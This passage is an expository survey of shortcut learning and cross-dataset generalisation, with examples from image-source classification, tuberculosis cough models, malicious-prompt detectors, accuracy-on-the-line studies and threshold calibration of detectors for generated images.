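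The datasets of 2011 were small, but a network can also tell apart the much larger collections that came later. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a modern network on a million images from each of three web collections: YFCC, from the photo site Flickr; CC, from the wider internet; and DataComp, from a general crawl of the web. The network named the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

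To test whether the network was only picking up file compression or colour settings, Liu and He degraded the images with noise, blur and low resolution. Accuracy was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels. As a second control, they split YFCC at random into three "datasets" and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise the training images, but its accuracy on new images was at chance. The signatures must therefore come from how people collected the images.

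Their results for other combinations of datasets fit this explanation. The network scored above 80% on 16 of the 20 possible combinations of three datasets out of six. The four exceptions are the four combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web crawl.

When a model trains on a single dataset, every example has the same signature, so the signature can't help predict the label. Any shortcut the model learns must be something that varies within the dataset, like the grass. But developers often pool several collections, and if the share of positives differs between them, the model can use the signature to predict the label.

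### When the collection predicts the label

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia detectors carry over between hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the detector did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and much of its performance came from combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

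Identifying the source dataset would help Fomin's detectors of malicious prompts even more. The benchmark combines 18 datasets (17 after the merger) with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Eleven datasets contain only one class, so anything that identifies one of them also reveals the label.

Fomin lists the size and class share of each collection, so we can work out how well a detector could do by knowing only which collection a prompt came from. Suppose a guesser never sees the prompts and scores each one by the share of malicious prompts in its collection. On the pooled benchmark, it gets an AUROC of 0.97 and an accuracy of 90%. The probe's cross-validated AUROC of 0.996 is much less impressive compared with 0.97 than with the 0.5 expected by chance. The guesser would have no basis for scoring prompts from a new collection.

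The activations contain the information that such a guesser needs. Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier that used the raw final-layer activations, as the main detector did, reached 89.1%.

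Detectors built on four language models all did worse on collections left out of training:

| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gaps range from about 8 to about 17 points, and the cross-validation scores did not predict which models would have large ones. Results on individual collections varied even more. On one that contains only malicious prompts, the Llama detector caught 98.9% and the detector on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

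Collections with a single class don't explain the whole gap. Six of the datasets come with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare the Llama detector's accuracy on each one with and without that dataset's training examples. Accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower without them. The largest drop, from 94.5% to 69.1%, was on a collection with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, so they are not exactly comparable. Across the five collections with a reasonable mix of both classes, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out averaged 12.5 points.

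### Coughs and countries

Shortcuts of this kind can also appear when every part of a collection contains both classes. Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, studied models that estimate from a cough whether a person has tuberculosis, which could be a cheap way to decide who needs a laboratory test. Earlier studies had reported AUROCs of around 0.95, almost always on small private datasets and without testing on anyone else's data.

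One study used three public cough datasets: CODA, recorded in several countries in Asia and Africa, TBscreen, from Nairobi, and a dataset from Zambia. Its best neural network, trained on the Zambian coughs, scored 0.76 on Zambian participants it had not heard before. The same network scored 0.58 on CODA and 0.63 on TBscreen's spontaneous coughs. It reached 0.74 on coughs that TBscreen's participants produced on request, but in that subset each device had recorded only five or six people without tuberculosis. Networks trained on CODA or TBscreen scored below 0.6 on other data.

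Zhang and colleagues could look for the shortcut directly in CODA, because both the recording phone and the share of participants with tuberculosis differed between countries. They rebuilt the best entry from a public competition on the CODA data and compared the average probability of tuberculosis it predicted in each country with the actual rate among that country's participants. The actual rate accounted for 95% of the variance in the averages for people without tuberculosis (R² = 0.95) and 89% for people with it.

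With so few countries (CODA covers seven), a high R² could partly be luck, so the slope of the fitted line is more informative. For people without tuberculosis, it was 1.20. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, 16% of participants from Tanzania and 48% of those from Madagascar had the disease. On the fitted line, the average predicted probability for people without tuberculosis is therefore 0.38 higher at Madagascar's rate than at Tanzania's. If clinics used one fixed threshold, they would flag nearly everyone in some countries and nearly no one in others.

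*External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) reports on a test in Peru of eleven models from the same competition. The developers had built the models from the coughs of 2,143 adults in seven countries. The models' AUROCs were between 0.689 and 0.743 on the competition's own data, but between 0.480 and 0.615 on 303 coughing adults from health facilities in Lima. All the patients in the Peruvian test were from one city, so recognising countries from their phones could no longer help a model. This corresponds to the "shortcut absent" row of the cow example, although the test can't rule out other causes.

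### Failures without a shortcut

Scores can also fall for reasons other than shortcuts, such as a change of recording device. The Zambian dataset allows an unusually clean test of this because researchers there often recorded the same participants on several devices at once, a professional audio recorder and three models of phone. The people, their illnesses and the clinics were largely the same on every device, so the main difference was the microphone and its software. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from one device and tested it on the others, always with participants who were not in the training data.

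Scores were generally lower on recordings from a device that the network had not trained on, probably because the network had learned sound patterns that one microphone captures and another changes. The drop can't come from the network using the type of phone as a shortcut for detecting illness, because a network trained on recordings from only one phone can't learn to link phones to illness.

Training on three devices and testing on the fourth worked better on average than training on one. On the audio recorder, networks trained on a single phone scored 0.675, 0.655 and 0.725, and a network trained on all three phones scored 0.732. The three phones together covered hardly more people than each one alone, and the advantage remained when Zhang and colleagues kept the number of training samples equal. But the gain over the best single phone was only 0.007, so choosing the right phone mattered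 about as much as using several.

Differences between the patients in each dataset are another possible cause. To estimate their effect, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression without audio, using nine facts about each participant: age, sex, smoking, HIV status, previous tuberculosis, cough duration, fever, weight loss and night sweats. Trained on the Zambian data, this model scored 0.75 on that dataset, about the same as the neural network trained on cough audio. It scored 0.65 on TBscreen and 0.66 on CODA, where the cough network had scored 0.63 and 0.58.

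Zhang and colleagues found that a clinical model based on questionnaire answers lost less on other datasets than a cough network did, and they conclude that recording conditions are probably the main reason why cough models fail. Their results support this only in part. The clinical model's score fell by about 0.10 on TBscreen and 0.09 on CODA, even though it uses no recordings, while the cough network's score fell by 0.13 and 0.18. Differences between populations may therefore account for half of the cough network's loss or more, if they affect both kinds of model equally. The network's loss may also be somewhat exaggerated, because Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using the same source-dataset scores that they report, which makes those scores too high.

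The effect of a clinical feature on a model's prediction can also depend on the training dataset. Weight loss was linked to a higher predicted risk in all three models, but smoking raised the predicted risk in the model trained on Zambian data and lowered it in the other two.

The target dataset can also contain something the source lacks, such as the entire categories of attack that Fomin left out of training. A detector can score lower on these even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, because it can hardly learn to recognise a kind of prompt it has never seen.

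### Can developers remove the shortcuts?

If shortcuts cause much of the gap, removing them should raise cross-dataset scores. Fomin tried seven ways to remove them, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma. The score changes below are in points, averaged over the left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the detector against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
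| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by one over the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by one over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set 22 features that look like shortcuts to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

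None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. Fomin compares the changes with the 8.4-point gap on Llama, which isn't quite a fair comparison because that gap is in AUROC and the changes appear to be in accuracy. But the accuracy gaps on single collections were as large as 25 points, so the conclusion is the same. Fomin did not search each remedy's settings exhaustively, and the first remedy gave different results from one training run to the next.

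The most informative attempt was deleting directions, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. When Fomin deleted 16 random directions instead, accuracy hardly changed (−0.02 points on average over ten tries), so the loss came from the particular directions that identify datasets. The effect on single collections ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. Fomin thinks the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify a malicious prompt. This seems plausible, because a collection of one kind of attack differs from the others in the kind of attack. In the cow example, a developer could drop the shortcut because it and the real cause were separate numbers, but here the same direction may carry some of both.

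Fomin also tried to find the individual shortcuts. The method compares a feature's weight in the full detector with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn, and marks the feature as a shortcut if the weight ever falls below half its original value. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama detector were shortcuts. Other reasonable cut-offs give counts from 7 to 28.

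Removing all 14 barely changed the average AUROC on left-out collections that contained both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap."

The result doesn't rule out shortcuts either. The autoencoder produces 131,072 features, so a detector that loses 14 of them has many possible substitutes. If a hundred features each measured the greenness of the background, deleting a few would change very little. The experiment shows that these 14 features don't cause the failure by themselves, but many small shortcuts together still might.

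Zhang and colleagues also tried established methods for making models robust to new datasets, but these did not consistently improve results on outside data. They had more success with changes to the data and the recordings. In one version of the cough model, they balanced the training examples by country as well as by disease, cut the audio down to the cough itself, removed the highest frequencies and used a simpler network. The slope between a country's tuberculosis rate and the model's predictions for healthy people fell from 1.20 to 0.33. They made all the changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown.

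More varied training data seems to help too. Liu and He trained image models without labels on each of six collections and on an equal mix of all six, using the same total number of images each time. On every collection, the model trained on that collection did best, but the model trained on the mix had the best average over the six. There was a similar benefit with the Zambian phones. But variety can hurt if the sources also differ in how often each label appears. If one phone records mostly sick people and another mostly healthy ones, a model trained on both can learn to predict sickness from the phone.

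## How well does a score on one dataset predict the score on another?

A model's score on held-out data from its source dataset is often higher than its score on other datasets, but it can still help in choosing between models. If one model beats another on the source, it may also beat it on the target, and for many pairs of datasets this pattern is surprisingly consistent. Researchers disagree about how far the pattern extends and what it implies about shortcuts.

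### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues published a test of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the source, scored each one on held-out source data and on the target, and plotted each model as a point. In most of the plots the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

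| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | ImageNet-V2, a new test set that follows the original recipe | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, also a remake | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with photos from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
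| Wildlife photos (pretrained models) | Photos from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos (models trained from scratch) | Photos from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size or training time moved it along the line relating scores on the two datasets. Even models trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 lay on the same line as models trained on all of it.

For the axes of these plots, Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, which reverses the $\Phi$ in the AUROC formula for the cow model. They did this because accuracy can't go above 100%, so a relation between two accuracies can only be straight over a limited range. The probit function turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, and it has no upper limit. It stretches the top of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.36, while going from 50% to 55% is a step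 of 0.13.

The lines mostly lie below the diagonal, on which the two accuracies are equal. If a line passes through 50% on both axes and has a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale, four models would score as follows.

| Accuracy on the source | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% |

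Every source score is 4 to 9 points higher than the target score, but the order of the models is the same in both columns. A developer with labels for the target could score a few models there, fit the line, and predict the others' target accuracy from their source scores. The classical bounds can't be used this way because they only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be.

### Where a straight line could come from

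Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting that produces such a line. Two classes are equally common, and the features are Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ in the positive class, mean $-\mu$ in the negative class, and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the class from the sign of $w \cdot x$. For a positive example, $w \cdot x$ has mean $w \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so the classifier's accuracy is $\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$.

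On the target, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Putting these into the formula and taking the probit of both accuracies gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{target}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\|w\|}$$

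The slope $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every classifier, and it is below 1 if the target has a weaker signal or more noise. Only the last term differs between classifiers. It contains the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a random direction, which is typically about 0.01 with 10,000 features, so the points lie almost exactly on the line.

This argument holds only if the change in the data is unrelated to the models' weights. The line could disappear if an adversary who knew the models chose $\Delta$. A shortcut that stops working is a similar case, because the data then change in the direction the models rely on.

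In this setting, the linear relationship between scores should also break down when the target changes the covariance of the features by more than a constant factor. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with independent noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

Miller and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 and its remakes, without any training on CIFAR-10. These networks' scores lay on a different line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore explains part of the drop. The rest occurs because the remakes are harder for current models, though people do about equally well on the remakes and the original.

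### The tumour images

Camelyon17, the breast-cancer image dataset in Miller and colleagues' study, is the best-known exception. Models with equal accuracy at the training hospitals differed so much in accuracy at a new one that the source score was almost no help in choosing a model to use there. Pretraining the models on ImageNet did not make the source score a better predictor. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the differences between models but didn't remove them.

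Part of the spread may come from the test set. Many of the image patches come from the same slide and look alike, so a model tends to get them all right or all wrong. Scores on thousands of patches can then vary as much as scores on a much smaller test set. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a dataset with altered copies of a few images. Target accuracy varied far more when the copies were in the test set than when they were in the training set. This can explain the scatter in the points but not a downward slope.

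### Better on the source, worse on the target

The cow model from the previous section can produce a rising or a falling pattern. Its output is the shape number plus $g$ times the grass number, so a larger $g$ means it relies more on the shortcut. In the source, grass separates the classes by 2. The table gives the AUROCs of four such models on the source and on two targets where grass is a weaker clue.

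| Weight on grass ($g$) | Source (grass separates by 2) | Target where grass separates by 1 | Target where grass does not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

When the shortcut is absent from the target dataset, a better source score always means a worse target score. When the shortcut is half as strong in the target as in the source, target scores first rise and then dip slightly as source scores improve.

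Now suppose the models also differ in quality, because each adds random noise of variance $v$ to its scores. On a dataset where grass separates the classes by $s$, the AUROC becomes $\Phi\big((1+sg)/\sqrt{2(1+g^2+v)}\big)$. The denominator is the same for source and target, so dividing the target's probit by the source's gives $(1+sg)/(1+2g)$, which does not depend on $v$. If we plot target probit against source probit, models with the same $g$ and different amounts of noise therefore lie exactly on a rising line. For $g = 2$, its slope is 0.6 on the target where grass is half as strong and 0.2 on the target where grass is useless.

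A scatter plot of models' scores on two datasets slopes upward when the models differ mostly in how well they have learned the task, but it can slope downward when they differ mostly in how much they rely on a shortcut.

Teney, Lin and colleagues make a closely related criticism in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* ("ID" and "OOD" mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution). They say earlier studies found no falling lines because those studies covered too narrow a range of models. To test this, they took ten networks for the tumour images, identical in design but trained from different random starts. They retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the source data had lower accuracy on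 images from the new hospital.

The range of source accuracies was narrow, so they added about 24,000 more models from a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. With these included, target accuracy clearly rose with source accuracy up to a point and then fell. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the fall disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, like the one in a large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues that reported no trade-off.

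They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets. One of these is Waterbirds, a synthetic collection of bird photos in which the link between bird and background reverses between training and testing. In another, a language model sorts abstracts of scientific preprints from a different period than its training data.

Miller and colleagues had suggested that, where the linear relationship holds, developers could "focus on a single metric". Teney and colleagues reply that developers who keep only the models with the best source scores may discard those that would do best elsewhere, and will never see that a trade-off exists. The protocol above has the same weakness because it chooses settings using source data only. It gives a fair score for the chosen model, but may not pick the best one. With several source datasets, the inner loop of leave-one-dataset-out avoids much of the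 problem, because it chooses settings by their scores on datasets left out of training.

Teney and colleagues concede that they don't know how common inverse relations between source and target accuracy are. Their result doesn't make a low source score a good sign, because many models with low source accuracy also did badly on the target, and only target labels could identify the ones that did well.

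### Noisy labels

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions in which models that score higher on one dataset score lower on another. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world could serve as a shortcut for predicting the label. In the noisy version of the data, they corrupted each training label with probability 0.5.

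When the networks fitted every noisy label perfectly, those with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, even though the shortcut was still there. It was also positive, but weaker, when the labels were noisy and the networks stopped short of memorising them. Further tests suggested that noise without a shortcut wouldn't have made the relation negative in these data, so a negative relation seems to require both the memorised errors and the shortcut.

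A linear model gives an idea of the mechanism. To fit a wrong label, the model has to use irrelevant features that happen to single out that example. Suppose it has weights of 0.01 on 1,000 irrelevant features and gives some positive example a score of 3. If each of those features shifts by 0.5 in the target data, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5, to −2, and the answer is wrong, although no single weight is large. These features don't shift in the source data, so the same weights do little harm there.

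Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their simulations, adding training data with noisy labels kept raising source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because a larger dataset has more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

The proof assumes that the changes in the irrelevant features mostly oppose the model's weights. If the 1,000 changes had random directions, they would nearly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.16 instead of 5. A noise rate of 0.5 is also very high. The experiments show that a reversal can happen, but not how often ordinary datasets are noisy enough for one to occur.

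### Targets that share the source's shortcuts

A rising line might also appear because the target dataset has the same shortcuts as the source. A shortcut can keep helping after a mild shift, as grass does for the cow model.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks meant to test whether models avoid shortcuts are poor tests of this. Ordinary training often does best on them, ahead of methods designed to remove shortcuts. The paper derives the conditions under which a change of dataset reveals reliance on a shortcut. It concludes that accuracy on the line, a strong correlation between models' scores on the two datasets, should vanish when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show this correlation. For better tests, the paper recommends looking for natural events that changed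 a shortcut, such as a pandemic.

If they are right, a tight line is a reason to doubt that the benchmark is a good test for shortcuts. But in the cow calculation, models with the same weight on grass formed a perfect line, with a slope of only 0.2, even on the target where grass was useless. So the line is weak evidence about whether the target has changed the shortcut unless the plot includes models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees.

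Wenzel and colleagues, by contrast, do not consider a shortcut spurious if the correlation it relies on also holds on the target dataset. This is reasonable for a user whose data resemble the target, since a model that uses the correlation will be more accurate on average.

Average accuracy on a target dataset can hide subsets of examples on which models with higher source accuracy tend to do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several benchmarks and recorded which models classified each target example correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for the subset of examples on which accuracy had the most negative correlation with source accuracy. The table lists the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

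| Target | Examples | Largest subset where the relation reverses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, LabelMe photos | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photos from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
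| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on 77% of the images falls, but only if accuracy on the other 23% rises by more than three times as much.

Anyone who searches for a bad subset might find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. On the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce a reversal. A reversal requires examples that the weaker models get right and the stronger ones get wrong. The small result on PACS also suggests that the search can't find a large reversal in every dataset.

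These checks cover new models but not new images, so it is unclear whether new X-rays from the same hospitals would contain a similar subset. It is also hard to tell which patients are in the subset. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But one such category made up 68% of the subset and 61% of all the target images, a difference too small for a hospital to identify the affected patients in advance.

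The score on the source dataset was a good guide to which model would be most accurate on average at the new hospital, but it was misleading for most individual patients.

### Comparing models from different sources

In all of these studies, the models in a plot were trained on the same dataset. When each model is trained on a different dataset, its score on that dataset is even harder to interpret, because the datasets differ in difficulty.

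Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained seven "user models", each on a different collection of conversations. User models imitate the human side of a chat so that developers can test assistants without people. Suh and Chang scored them by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a user's message, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely options.

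| Tested on | Model trained on that dataset | Other models, except HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 6.41 | 6.53–6.71 | 7.05 |
| WildChat-4.8M | 6.36 | 6.70–6.92 | 7.38 |
| LMSYS | 5.43 | 6.14–6.22 | 6.72 |
| Arena | 5.75 | 6.06–6.26 | 6.80 |
| ShareChat | 7.33 | 8.28–8.40 | 9.07 |
| ShareGPT | 5.62 | 6.02–6.14 | 6.48 |
| HH-RLHF | 4.53 | 5.19–5.46 | 4.53 |

The model trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of chats by paid crowdworkers, has by far the best home score and the worst score on every other dataset. Much of its good home score comes from the dataset being easy, since models trained on other datasets reach 5.19 to 5.46 on HH-RLHF, about as good as the best home score among the other six. Suh and Chang suggest that the crowdworkers wrote formulaic prompts, which are easy to predict, and that a model learns little from them about other users.

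How easily a classifier could tell two datasets apart predicted transfer better. For each of the 21 pairs, Suh and Chang compared the classifier's accuracy with the average loss from using the other dataset's user model. The correlation was 0.86 for user models built on Qwen and 0.80 for those built on Llama. The two WildChat collections were the hardest to tell apart (63% accuracy, where guessing gets 50%), and swapping their user models raised perplexity by about 4%. For WildChat-1M and HH-RLHF, the increase was about 14%. The classifier is a useful first check because it takes little compute and needs no user model. But the 21 pairs come from only seven datasets, and HH-RLHF is in six of them, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

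How well correctness probes transfer between datasets can depend on the language model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict, before a language model begins its answer, whether the answer will be right. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 points more accurate than classifiers that see only features of the question, and the probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 4.4 points more accurate. When Kazei moved probes between PopQA, TriviaQA and a third question set without retraining them, the Llama probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, but transfer collapsed for the Qwen and Gemma probes.

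In this comparison, the probe with the larger margin over the baseline on its original dataset also scored better on other data. On Kazei's own question set, however, the probes for all three models beat the strongest baseline by only a few points, so a developer with only that dataset could not have predicted that Llama's probe would transfer. Three language models are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison suggests that a probe's margin over a baseline is more informative than its raw accuracy.

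### Does success on one target predict success on the next?

Many studies test a model on one other dataset and conclude that it generalises. That conclusion is safe only if models that do well on one new dataset usually do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models of several sizes on 128 or fewer examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others.

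The table gives the accuracy, averaged over three runs, of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from MNLI. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Tested on | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (source) | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 |

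OPT and OLMo2 have almost the same source score. A researcher who tested only on SciTail, which comes from science questions, would conclude that OPT generalises and OLMo2 barely does, while one who tested only on PAWS would conclude the reverse. Both models score well on SNLI, but those scores don't show which other datasets each model will fail on.

Scores on two targets agree partly because a better model tends to do better everywhere. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues scored each model at many points during fine-tuning and, for each target, fitted a curve that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy at the same point. The difference between actual and predicted accuracy shows whether the model does better or worse on that target than expected from its source accuracy. They then correlated these differences between pairs of targets.

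The correlations between scores on different targets showed no overall pattern. Scores on the same two targets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models. If one general ability to avoid shortcuts explained success on all the targets, the correlations should have been mostly positive.

The test has weaknesses that make this result less decisive. It tracks how a model's scores change during fine-tuning, and some of those changes are random. When a model stays at chance on a target, as OPT does on PAWS, the changes are only noise, so their correlations with changes on other targets mean little. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining, and they studied only one task.

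An earlier study by Sun and colleagues compared how several pretrained models ranked on different targets, which is closer to the choice a developer faces, but it didn't separate general quality from the ability to transfer. Even without the correlations, the accuracies in the table show that comparing models on a single target is risky. Averaged over the seven targets, OLMo2 scores 67.1 and OPT 63.5, yet OPT is ahead on three of them.

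## What does a score at chance level show?

OPT scored no better than guessing on PAWS. This shows that the model, used as it is, does not work on this dataset. It doesn't show why, and each possible cause needs its own check and remedy. The model's threshold may no longer fit, or the dataset may contain no signal that a model could learn. The signal may be there while the model relies on the wrong feature, or a real cue and a reversed shortcut may cancel out. The test may also have too few examples to tell a weak model from a useless one.

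### A threshold that no longer fits

*DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of AI-generated images. It relies on the observation that diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, can closely reconstruct generated images but not real photos. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) cites two later papers in which the detector's accuracy fell on other datasets, from 100% to 47% in one and from 99% to 50% in the other.

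Those figures are accuracies, and a detector that labels every image "real" also gets 50% on an even mix. Some detectors do give almost every image the same label. Duan quotes results for five other detectors on a collection of realistic images, and each was right on more than 96% of one class and less than 10% of the other. A detector called Fusing was right on 99.98% of one class and 0.02% of the other, so its overall accuracy of 57.09% is the larger class's share of the images.

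A score at chance level can result from a badly placed threshold, so AUROC should be computed as well, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of generated images, gives an example. The detector LASTED has an AUROC of 0.81 but catches only 12% of the generated images, because it scores almost all images, real and generated, below the default threshold.

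In a case like this, moving the threshold can help a lot. A detector's raw output $f(x)$ estimates the log-odds that image $x$ is generated, and the detector flags the image if $f(x) > 0$. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) replaced the 0 with a number $\alpha$, chosen using 100 labelled images from the target, and changed nothing else. The detector RINE, trained on ImageNet photos and images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, had 53.2% accuracy on images from another generator, GLIDE. With the new threshold, its accuracy was 97.3%. RINE must already have ranked the images almost perfectly, since no single threshold can reach 97.3% on a balanced test set unless the AUROC is at least 0.94.

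Yang and colleagues suggest that detectors learn the particular flaws of the generators they train on. Images from a new generator lack some of those flaws, so their scores all shift towards "real", although the detector may still rate these images as more likely to be fake than real photos.

A new threshold did not improve the accuracy of another detector, CNNSpot, on images from the generator BigGAN, which was 49.98% before and 49.08% after. Yang and colleagues' label-free method, which puts the threshold near the middle of the scores, gave 38.1%. On a balanced test set, an accuracy below 50% means that the detector flags a larger share of the real photos than of the generated images, so CNNSpot's ranking was partly reversed. This was not visible in the original 50%, probably because nearly all the scores were on one side of the default threshold.

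Medical models can have the same problem. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained models on photographs of the back of the eye from Bangladesh and tested them on other datasets. One model was RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal photographs. On REFUGE, which has 80 eyes with glaucoma and 720 without, it detected 98.8% of the glaucoma cases but correctly classified only 8.1% of the healthy eyes. Its accuracy was about 17%, far below the 90% it would get by always answering "healthy", yet its AUROC was 0.816.

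Resetting the threshold recovers much less when the ranking is mediocre. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained 45 networks, using five standard image architectures, three public glaucoma datasets (ACRIMA, ORIGA and RIM-ONE DL) and three random seeds. The average AUROC was 0.913 within datasets and 0.702 across them. Specificity, the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared, fell from 0.870 to 0.506 at the thresholds chosen on source data.

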